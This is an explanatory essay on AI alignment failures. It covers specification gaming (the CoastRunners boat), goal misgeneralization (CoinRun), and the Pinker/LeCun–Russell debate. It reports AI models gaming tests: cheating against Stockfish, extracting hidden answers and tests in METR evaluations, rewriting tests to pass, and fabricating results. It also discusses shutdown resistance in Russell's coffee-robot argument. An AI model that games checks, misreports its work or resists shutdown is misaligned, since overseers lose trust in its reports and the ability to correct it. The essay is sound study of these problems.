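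The list can't show how often objectives fail, because nobody submits the ones that worked. Clark and Amodei say themselves that an imperfect measure often works well. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a mathematical paper from 2022 that also opens with the boat, offers a more general reason to expect gaps. Suppose that people want an agent to do well on a true measure but reward it on a substitute. The substitute is hackable if some change in the agent's behaviour raises its score on the substitute and lowers it on the true measure. An agent's expected reward is a weighted sum,

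$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

where $\pi$ is its way of behaving, $d_\pi(s,a)$ is how often it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for doing so. Two such sums are like two tilted boards. Unless both tilt in exactly the same direction, some step leads up one and down the other. If an agent can behave in any way at all, including at random, a substitute is therefore unhackable only if it ranks every behaviour as the true measure does, or if one of the two gives everything the same score.

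This means that almost any imperfect objective has a gap somewhere, though training may not find it and much harm may not follow. When an agent can choose only among a limited number of behaviours, some imperfect substitute objectives can't be hacked. Laidlaw's remedy similarly restricts the agent's behaviour. He leaves the objective imperfect but keeps the agent close to a reference behaviour, which in CoastRunners could be the way people normally steer. He reports that this works better than earlier methods. However, an agent tied to familiar behaviour will probably also find fewer moves like AlphaGo's.

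### Why the boat can mislead

The boat is an awkward example for correcting the belief that alignment failures are programmers' errors, because people did choose a poor objective. Clark and Amodei call the reward function faulty, admit that they made a wrong assumption, and begin their advice with careful reward design. The bicycle had ridden in circles 18 years earlier, which makes the choice look worse. A reader could fairly complain that somebody at OpenAI should have checked how the game awards points.

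But that reader may not notice that the same scoring worked for people. Clark and Amodei expect that the vast majority of human players would try to finish the course. People know what a race is, so the designers could award points for hitting targets without players abandoning the race to stay in the lagoon. The scoring became a problem only when OpenAI trained an AI player guided by the score alone.

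Retellings also differ on who was to blame. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent received a shaping reward for hitting the targets, which sounds as if engineers had designed the targets to guide it. In OpenAI's own account, the targets were part of the game, and the researchers' mistake was to rely on a score someone else designed for human players. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, classifies the incident as one the AI caused unintentionally.

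Krakovna's list includes at least one failure that was caused by a bug. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to write text that people would like, and a change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write fluent obscenities. The boat's code contained no such mistake. Neither case shows an audience that an AI can also fail when its objective is correct, as the CoinRun agent did.

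### Reward hacking in current models

Some recent language models have also exploited loopholes, though an audience could decide that the boat's behavior belongs to the past or to video games. After discussing Krakovna's list, Hasegawa-Johnson's *Reward Hacking*, a 2026 lecture for students at the University of Illinois, describes language models that researchers told to beat Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Some models started a second copy of Stockfish to get advice, replaced their opponent with a weaker version, or overwrote the board. Weaker models cheated only when the researchers nudged them to, which is consistent with more capable systems finding more loopholes. Someone could object that the researchers had asked only for a win and had let the models access the files, so the objective was again a poor one.

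That objection is harder to make about a test from June 2026. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

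The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so an estimate of 270 hours is far longer than any task in the test. METR believed, partly from other test results, that Sol was not much more capable than other leading models. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. In documentation that R&D World quotes, OpenAI acknowledges "instances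 of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

The boat broke no rule, because CoastRunners allows players to circle. Sol, by contrast, sometimes did things that its instructions ruled out, so a forgotten instruction is a less convincing explanation for its behavior. Still, METR believes that prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

Models also cheat outside formal tests. Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models often cheat on very difficult, long-running tasks and don't make this clear in their results. People disagree about how common this is in everyday programming. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* objected that the post relied too much on personal experience, and said that models cheat fairly regularly in ordinary use.

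Developers' ignorance can't be the whole explanation. According to the online essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, everyone in the field knows that loopholes in training tasks teach models to cheat, and buyers of training tasks reportedly value resistance to such cheating above any other quality. The essay asks why the cheating continues even though the share of faulty tasks is probably falling.

Many users encounter the same problem as behavior that looks like stupidity. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* gives the example of a programming assistant that, when asked to fix some code, rewrites the tests so that the code passes. The assistant could have left the tests alone, but training had rewarded it for passing them. The essay explains invented facts similarly. Suppose a right answer earns one point in training, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn none. A model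 that is right with probability $p$ averages $p$ points for guessing and none for saying "I don't know", so it does better to guess however unsure it is.

The essay goes too far if it means that training rewards account for every such error. A model that has never come across a fact lacks the ability to state it, and the reward explains why it answers anyway. Developers could deduct $c$ points for each wrong answer, so that guessing would raise the expected score only if $p > c/(1+c)$, which for $c = 1$ means being more than half sure. Like rewarding the boat for finishing, this is a sensible repair, but it requires graders who can tell when an answer is wrong. If they can't, a convincing invention earns full marks, as the simulated hand did by hovering in front of the camera.

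## The objection that nobody would be so stupid: Pinker, LeCun and their critics

Some eminent scholars have held a version of the programmer-error reading in which the error is foolish design rather than a mistyped line of code. They argue that the disasters alignment researchers describe could happen only if the designers were fools, and that fools could not build such powerful machines. The best known are Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks who was directing AI research at Facebook when he made the argument.

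Both were reacting to stories about wishes that go wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made one of them famous in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells it in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022). People give a superintelligent AI the goal of producing as many paper clips as possible, and it uses its intelligence to take control of all the world's resources. It maximizes paper clip production, but humanity dies out.

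Bostrom's story depends on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a machine could be highly intelligent and still pursue only paper clips. The instrumental convergence thesis is that an intelligent agent will tend to protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal.

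The other story is about King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and whose food and family then turned to gold too. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker traces its use in this debate to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, still tells it. According to Spoken Goods' *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett*, a summary of a podcast interview, he also applies it to the race between AI companies, which he says are driven by greed to pursue a technology that could well cause human extinction.

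The Midas and paper clip stories are awkward explanations of alignment because in both, someone makes a foolish request without thinking it through. A reader who already suspects that programmers are careless will feel that the stories prove it.

### Pinker's brilliant but stupid machine

In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker lists more stories of this kind. An AI with the goal of maintaining the water level behind a dam floods a town. Another, with the goal of making people happy, puts everyone on a dopamine drip, or fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces if it learned about happiness from pictures of smiling faces.

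Pinker calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet "so moronic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it. They also require an AI that can work out how to rewire brains but not what a simple request means. Pinker thinks that weighing conflicting goals and grasping a speaker's intentions are part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to install them. In his view, a robot would respond to "Grab the waiter" by lifting the man over its head only in a television comedy. He expects AI to develop like any other technology, in small steps, with tests before release and constant adjustment afterwards.

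### LeCun's car without brakes

In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved by natural selection. AI systems did not evolve this way, they say, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, Russell and several other researchers joined the discussion, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves. Russell answered that a machine can resist being switched off without having an instinct to do so. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose the coffee is worth one point and a person nearby has a probability $\varepsilon$ of switching the robot off before it gets there. The robot averages $1-\varepsilon$ points if it leaves the person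 alone, and gets the full point if it presses a button that disables them. Pressing the button is therefore better for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, even though nobody gave the robot hatred, ambition or a wish to live.

LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, and "rather incompetent" not to have a way of adding more safeguards later. He added that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that if everything else failed, people could attack the machine physically or build a second AI solely to neutralise it. He compared Russell's warning to pointing out that cars without brakes would kill people, and asked "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

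Later in the thread, LeCun wrote, "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such." He expected ordinary mistakes, but the only explanations he allowed for the worst outcomes were the two that laypeople also give, an incredibly stupid designer or a malicious one.

### Understanding a request and acting on it

The objection combines three premises, of which Pinker leans mostly on the first two and LeCun on the third:

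1. A very capable AI will understand what people mean.
2. An AI that understands what people mean will do it.
3. If there is any danger that it won't, the designers will foresee the danger and prevent it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, warned against taking the first for granted in *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008). He quotes tutors' stories about beginners in programming. One student wrote polite explanations of what he wanted into his code, because he didn't see how else the computer would understand. Another's program printed a shopping bill before calculating it, and he thought the computer should reorder the steps, since the right order was obvious. Yudkowsky argues that people imagine a little ghost in the machine that reads the instructions and decides how to follow them. There is no ghost, so what seems obvious to the programmer will happen only if somebody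 builds a machine that does it.

One reader pointed out that the second student had merely chosen the wrong programming language, because some languages work out the order of the steps themselves. But people had to build those languages first. Developers have since built something much closer to the ghost by training language models on enormous amounts of human writing. Current chatbots rarely have trouble with a phrase like "kill the light", so the first premise is now mostly true of them. This is a point in Pinker's favour, because the AI that arrived is unlike the predicted machine that floods a town without realising that people would mind.

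The success came from learning. *Are there really no ghosts in the machine?*, a forum post from 2015, argues that Yudkowsky ignores learning, and that researchers now create programs that learn instead of designing an AI from scratch. The criticism is fair, since Yudkowsky traces everything a machine does back to instructions that people decided on. But learning makes carelessness a worse explanation of failures, because a designer who didn't write the behaviour had less chance to get it right or wrong.

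The second premise is much weaker than the first. A good poker player understands what her opponents want and uses this to take their money. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), makes the point in reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks thinks that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell agrees that the machine may well understand them. But he argues that if its best plan causes problems for people, its goal must have left out something they value, so the machine can have no reason to avoid the damage.

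Pinker supplies the best argument for Russell's side. He dismisses the fear of power-hungry robots by writing that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he told Russell that what you want and how to get it are logically independent questions. If so, a brilliant machine need not share its users' goals. Intelligence may include the ability to weigh conflicting goals, but a machine can weigh only the goals it has. If those don't include the safety of the town below the dam, it has no conflict to resolve.

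In the podcast, Pinker did suggest how intelligence could lead to morality. Anyone whose interests depend on how others treat them has to persuade those others, and can't do so by insisting that only their own interests count. This may explain why clever people find it worthwhile to be fair, but it is less reassuring about a machine so powerful that it doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill, the case that worried Bostrom.

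Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, defended the idea that a machine that understands what people want will do it in a 2014 paper about a "Maverick Nanny", an AI that forces dopamine drips on people to make them happy. He argued that a machine with such a twisted idea of happiness would make equally bad mistakes about everything else, and so would never become powerful. He would be right if the machine were confused, but Russell worries about a machine that knows people would hate the drip and forces it on them anyway, because its training or its programmers gave it a goal that the drip satisfies. Its plan counts as a mistake only if its goal was to do what people meant.

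Mitchell remembers an old computer with a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". When she mistyped something, she could enter DWIM and the machine would guess what she had intended, often correctly. Developers might want to give a superintelligent machine the same goal, but they would have to do so before it was clever enough to explain to them how. If they got the goal slightly wrong, the finished machine might understand their error better than they did, but it would have no reason to correct it.

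Language models have made the timing problem less severe. They learned to understand requests long before they could act as drastically as Bostrom's machine, and developers can use this understanding in training. But a chatbot that can tell when someone wants frank criticism of a poem may still flatter them if flattery earned better ratings in training.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that extracted hidden source code during METR's tests, is a similar case. Sol completed tasks that take skilled people many hours, so it is unlikely to have cheated because it misunderstood the instructions. Asking such a model what its instructions mean won't reveal whether it is inclined to follow them, just as a job interview won't reveal whether an applicant will steal. The paper clip and smiley face examples illustrate this problem poorly because they suggest a machine that misunderstands what it is told.

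### Would the designers see it coming?

LeCun can accept everything above, since he expects the designers to add safeguards. In Russell's coffee example, they could subtract $c$ points for disabling a person. Pressing the button would then be worth $1-c$, and the robot would press it only if $c$ were smaller than $\varepsilon$. If the person has a 1% chance of switching the robot off, any penalty above 0.01 stops the robot from pressing the button.

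But there may be many ways to avoid being switched off. If the penalty for method $i$ is $c_i$, the robot will resist whenever

$$\min_i c_i < \varepsilon$$

so the designers have to penalise every method adequately. A method they have not thought of carries no penalty at all. Zador showed by accident how easily this happens. Arguing that killing people would rarely be the best plan, he said that an all-powerful robot could just as well put an impenetrable force field round its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid. A penalty for harming people, which sounds like an obvious safeguard, would not have ruled it out.

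Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the thread, asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell answered, citing social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this settled the matter, because Facebook had capable engineers and a platform that reached billions of people, and it had still chosen an objective that it later had to abandon.

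LeCun found the Facebook story unremarkable. He wrote that nobody can predict every effect of a set of incentives, so people must be able to change the incentives when bad effects appear. In his view, governments have always done this with laws, and it should be easier with machines because engineers can alter a machine's objective directly. He expected errors along the way, as with early airliners that lost wings and early cars without seat belts.

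This position differs from the one about brakes and is more reasonable. LeCun first argued that competent designers would not leave out the safeguards. Here he concedes that they sometimes will, and relies on them to notice and correct the problem. Early cars lacked seat belts, though their designers were not unbelievably stupid. The argument now depends on whether people will have enough time to correct a powerful AI and will still be able to.

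Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, tried to mediate between the two sides. He wrote that a badly chosen objective does limited, local damage when agents are weak. More powerful agents can more easily exploit the gap between the objective and what people wanted, and they do more damage, so he worried that people would have less warning. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

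Russell doubts that people will still be able to correct such a machine. A superintelligent system would foresee that someone might switch it off, and would take steps to prevent this because it can't reach its objective once it is off. He says that planning to "just switch it off" is like planning to beat AlphaGo, the Go program, by putting stones on the right squares. The coffee robot would resist a change to its objective for the same reason. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain what people want, and so avoid interfering with things whose value to people is unclear. Bengio liked this approach, and LeCun agreed that designers must be able to update objectives. By the end of the exchange, they differed mainly over how likely someone is to build a powerful machine that people can't correct.

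LeCun also argued that the AI systems of 2019 did not pursue objectives once they were in use. Developers trained them in advance, and afterwards they carried out their task without regard to the objective, so he thought they could not spontaneously depart from what they had learned. But the agent that followed a bad guide round the coloured spheres also took no account of its objective after training. It failed because it kept to what it had learned, and so lost points.

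Pinker's trust in testing has a similar problem. He quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because to them that is just what building bridges means. Russell objects that a culture of safety works only when people point out how things could fail, so it is odd to cite that culture as a reason not to discuss AI's dangers. He adds that the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima happened in advanced societies that had such a culture. Testing also finds mainly the problems that testers think to look for. OpenAI's engineers tested ChatGPT, but they took months to notice the goblins.

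### Mitchell's doubts about inserting goals

Mitchell, whose objection differs from Pinker's, doubts that a mind could become superintelligent before people had inserted a goal. She writes that human intelligence is closely connected to goals, values, a sense of self and a social and cultural environment, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests intelligence could exist apart from these. She thinks a generally intelligent AI would have to develop its goals through some kind of upbringing, as people do.

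If Mitchell is right, the paper clip story is wrong about how an AI would get its goal. But LeCun's plan also looks harder, since it relies on engineers being able to change a machine's objective directly. Carelessness becomes a less natural explanation for failures, too. Developers influence how a language model turns out without writing the result, and in that one respect training resembles raising a child. When a child from a good home grows up to be cruel, people don't usually attribute it to a careless mistake by the parents.

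Her evidence comes from humans, however, and machines may be different. Russell considers it obvious to engineers that goals and abilities can vary independently, since reinforcement learning works with any reward. In his example, a self-driving car doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 when it becomes a better driver. That settles the matter for a car whose destination someone types in, but not for a language model, because its developers can choose a reward but can't be sure which goal the model will learn from it.

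Mitchell also doubts that machines can easily learn human values by watching people. People want an AI to be truthful, for example, but sometimes want it to hold back the truth to protect someone's privacy or avoid an insult. She agrees with Russell that nobody can write down in advance everything people care about. But Russell wants researchers to work on the problem urgently, while Mitchell thinks they can't even define it without a better theory of intelligence.

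### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

Pinker and LeCun have repeated their conclusions elsewhere. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reprints a passage in which Pinker calls a system that makes paper clips and ignores every other goal "artificially stupid", and says no technologically sophisticated society would invent one and give it power. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI below 1%.

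Field wanted to know why experts disagree so widely, and surveyed 111 of them. Most were academic researchers, and all had either postgraduate experience in machine learning or a published paper. Many did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety:

| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
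| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency to pursue subgoals such as self-preservation whatever the main goal | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

(Field's summary gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that it is the share who knew the idea at least fairly well.)

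Experts who knew less about these ideas tended to worry less. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The survey gives only modest support for this. About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Experts can also accept the idea without knowing the term.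 Just over half of the participants agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

Ignorance explains LeCun's view particularly poorly. When Bengio asked for his response to Russell's point, LeCun wrote that he did understand instrumental convergence, but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where brilliant designers give machines moronic objectives. Field also had participants read a short passage. Some read an excerpt from Russell, and others read a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but their opinions barely changed after any of the passages. With only 87 people reaching the final part of the survey, Field could not show that reading had any effect.

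## CoinRun: how researchers explain a goal nobody wrote

Pinker and LeCun both expected competent engineers to choose a sensible objective, or to correct it if it went wrong. In 2021, five researchers gave an AI agent an objective that is hard to fault, but the agent learned to pursue a different one.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for getting the coin, which always lay at the far right in training. It trained on 100,000 levels with different layouts, for 200 million time steps, until it played well. The researchers then tested it on new levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agent still jumped the obstacles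 and dodged the monsters, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. When the team later presented the work as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they compared this failure with a plain loss of ability, which they caused by changing the contrast of the picture the agent receives.

The agent picked up many coins in the moved-coin levels, but mostly because they were in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin at random positions. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, they found it jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay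 in plain view behind it. Shah and colleagues, who also repeated the experiment, made the coin invisible, and their agent's score hardly changed.

The agent may not have learned to "get to the end of the level" either, although *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* and many other retellings describe its goal that way. Koch and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there, but theirs went through and kept going right all 114 times it got that far. The agent's network also has a second output, an estimate of future reward that the training code uses to judge moves. This estimate was highest when the agent was just short of the wall, and it did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. The two outputs had learned different proxies for the coin.

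### An invented example with 1,000 levels

The training score could not have favoured heading for the coin over just going right. Suppose there are 1,000 training levels, each with one coin at the right-hand end, and each coin is worth one point. Two agents are equally good at avoiding obstacles, but one heads for the coin and the other just goes right. Both score 1,000. Training changes the weights to raise the score, and making the second agent more like the first would not raise it.

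Now move the coin in 50 of the levels, and suppose that the agent going right misses it every time. The scores become 1,000 and 950, so training has a reason to prefer the agent that heads for the coin. (In practice the other agent would hit some of the moved coins by accident. If it did so as often as Armstrong's agent, it would miss about 20 and score roughly 980, which is still a difference.)

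The general definition has the same structure. Let $R$ be the reward the designers chose and $R'$ a proxy, such as a reward for going right. Write $\pi^{R}$ and $\pi^{R'}$ for the behaviour that does best on each, and $\pi$ for what the agent really does. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when

$$\pi \approx \pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ on the training levels}, \qquad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ on the new ones.}$$

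When two goals earn the same score in training, other factors determine which one the agent learns. Koch and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a proxy if it is simpler than the real objective, gives feedback more often, or is easier to predict. Going right is a very simple strategy, and an agent can do it without recognising a coin. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow gem in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a yellow star and a red gem, it went for the star, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner. Nobody had decided that colour should matter more than shape, and the training levels didn't favour either.

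The team also tried the equivalent of moving the 50 coins, training agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the training levels. As the share rose, the agents ran past the coin less often. One reader estimated from the published chart that 2% cut these misses to a third. The reader also noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often as the share grew, and guessed that a few moved coins might teach an agent that running right isn't enough before it can do anything more complicated.

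### Nothing to point at

In CoinRun, the line of code that gives a reward for the coin is correct, and each training level is a good one with a coin the agent can reach. The failure depends on levels that were missing from training, which makes it hard to show to someone looking for a programmer's mistake.

People who have heard about the boat that circled in a lagoon will want to repair the objective, but the CoinRun objective already matches what the designers wanted. Koch and colleagues tell the two cases apart by how well each agent scores on the objective it was given, which was very well for the boat and is badly for the CoinRun agent.

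This makes CoinRun the stranger of the two cases. The agent runs past the coin, which is puzzling to someone who pictures it as a player trying to score points. Like the agent that followed a bad guide, it acts only on what it learned in training, so missing the coin doesn't change its behavior.

Watching the agent in training would not have helped either, because there it collects the coins. Looking inside the network might even have been reassuring. An earlier analysis of a CoinRun agent, made on ordinary levels, suggested that the network valued the coin. jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post about the experiment, report that they ran this same agent on levels with moved coins, and it ignored them too. (Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the earlier analysis, replied that the original and the modified levels came from slightly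 different versions of the game, so the comparison of what goes on inside the network is a rough one.)

A reader may object that the test was unfair, because the coin was always at the right-hand end in training and nothing indicated which of the two counted. Koch and colleagues more or less agree. They say it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick the coin, and that this is exactly what makes the problem difficult, because realistic tasks are also likely to contain things that accompany the reward in training but not later. The objection is a good reason not to call the agent stupid, but it doesn't make the agent more useful to somebody who wants coins.

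CoinRun raises the question of whether the objective was really correct. Shah and colleagues distinguish the objective the designers wanted, the one they used in training, and the one that best describes the system's behaviour. The first two differ in the boat example but agree in CoinRun, where only the third is different. Someone like Hollander, who counts gaps in testing as ordinary bugs, could reply that the choice of training levels is part of the designers' specification, and that this part was incomplete. Either way, an engineer would change the levels and keep the reward as it is.

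### What "goal" means here

The word "goal" can also mislead, because it suggests that the agent wants something. Researchers slip into this language themselves. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that stays away from the coin as "too afraid" of the monsters beside it, and apologise for the wording in a footnote. Koch and colleagues, like Shah and colleagues, define goals by behaviour alone, so that an agent has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict what it will do.

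Shah and colleagues have an example in which the goal consists of three numbers. A program books flights for a woman called Alice and learns her tastes from her past bookings. It gives each flight a score,

$$\text{score} = \theta_{\text{cost}}\cdot\text{price} + \theta_{\text{stops}}\cdot\text{stops} + \theta_{\text{night}}\cdot\text{night},$$

and looks for values of $\theta$ that would have led to the choices Alice made. She dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, and her real values are −1, −5 and −3. The program happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2, which would suit someone who dislikes stops but enjoys paying more and flying at night. Both sets of values explain her two past bookings perfectly:

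| Flight on offer | Price | Stops | At night | Score, Alice's values | Score, learned values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip, booked | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| First trip, rejected | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| First trip, rejected | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Second trip, booked | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second trip, rejected | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second trip, rejected | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |

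Suppose the next trip offers two invented non-stop flights, one by day at a price of 3 and one by night at a price of 9. Alice would take the daytime flight. The program scores the daytime flight 3 and the night flight 11, so it books the night flight. The program has no wishes, its code has no bugs, and it got every training example right.

A person could print these three numbers and see that favoring high prices looks odd, but nobody can check the CoinRun agent this way because it has a great many weights, all unlabeled.

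### "Use more varied data"

Most people who understand the toy example will say that the designers should have moved the coin around. They are right about CoinRun. The results with 2% or more of the coins moved support this, and Shah and colleagues also found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each level went on to collect them anywhere.

Developers can also make better use of a few unusual levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training methods based on regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. In the toy example, an agent that always goes right has a regret of 0 on the 950 ordinary levels and 1 on the other 50, so a method that selects high-regret levels will keep training the agent on those 50. The paper also checks that the failures it studies are about goals. Its agents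 did well on levels where the real goal and the proxy coincide. On levels that separate the two, they were still capable enough to pursue the proxy, even though their training had never used it as a reward.

All of this helps only if some levels separate the two goals. If none do, the regret is zero everywhere. Somebody first has to think of moving the coin, and the history of CoinRun suggests that people can easily fail to do so. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The levels vary widely in layout and difficulty, but the coin is always at the far right, which did no harm for the original purpose. Koch and colleagues' experiment came more than two years later and was, as far as they know, the first to demonstrate a failure of this kind.

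Medicine has more serious examples. Shah and colleagues describe a program that was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, presumably because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. Another program was more likely to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. A developer of skin cancer software who didn't check for rulers today would be careless, but the first team to run into the problem had much less reason to look.

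Some features of the world are so constant that hardly anyone would think to vary them. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. It may have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange whatever she prefers. They add that during its training there was also no major world war and clean water was cheap in rich countries.

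An agent can also create the unfamiliar situation itself. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned a point for every tree it chopped down on a grid with room for ten. New trees grew faster when more were standing. With $n$ trees left, the chance of a new one at each step was

$$r = \max\!\left(10^{-6},\ 0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right),$$

which is about 29% with nine trees, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The agent kept learning throughout, with no separate test at the end. At first it was so clumsy that the forest stayed nearly full, and every improvement in its chopping earned more points. Nothing in its experience distinguished "chop sustainably" from "chop as fast as possible". Then it became good enough to cut down everything in most of its 256 copies of the forest, and for a long time it earned almost nothing. Eventually it learned to leave the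 last few trees standing, and the forest recovered. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees died out for good.

More variety at the start would have had to include forests that only a skilled woodcutter could produce. The agent did eventually correct itself, which gives some support to LeCun's confidence that people can fix errors as they appear. But it could do so only because the researchers had left a one-in-a-million chance of regrowth.

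Another approach is to have the system detect that its training was ambiguous and let a person choose the objective. Armstrong and colleagues showed their agent 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward, and an algorithm then found two objectives that fitted the agent's training. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen objective, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of new levels, compared with 59.13% before. When it pursued both objectives at once, without a person choosing, the figure was 65.42%. The algorithm is the proprietary product of Armstrong's company, which has an interest in the result, and even the better agent missed more than a quarter of the coins. The method also needed levels with moved coins before it could detect the ambiguity. Shah and colleagues discuss a similar system, which would keep every explanation that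 fits its training and defer to people when these disagree. They warn that it may be too cautious to be of much use.

### Explaining it to people who don't do research

Robert Miles, who explains specification gaming on YouTube, has also covered this subject, using the terms researchers used before "goal misgeneralisation" caught on. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) introduced those terms. Its co-author Evan Hubinger explained in a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, that outer alignment means matching the training objective to what people want, while inner alignment means matching what the model ends up pursuing to the training objective. In these terms, the boat is a failure of outer alignment and the CoinRun agent is a failure of inner alignment.

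Hubinger's paper mainly covers a special case in which the trained model itself searches through possible plans for one that scores well on its own objective. He calls such a model a mesa-optimizer. When the interviewer asked what "mesa" meant, Hubinger said it was a Greek prefix, the opposite of "meta".

One viewer who recommended Miles's channel advised watching the videos in order, because later ones build on earlier ones. *Mesa-Optimization*, a forum post for beginners, calls his video on the topic excellent and complains that the existing written explanations aren't simple enough. The post borrows a picture from the video and explains the idea step by step. It defines an optimizer as something that looks through many possibilities and selects some of them. Training is one optimizer, and it may produce a second, the trained AI. With two optimizers, the post says, people have two alignment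 problems.

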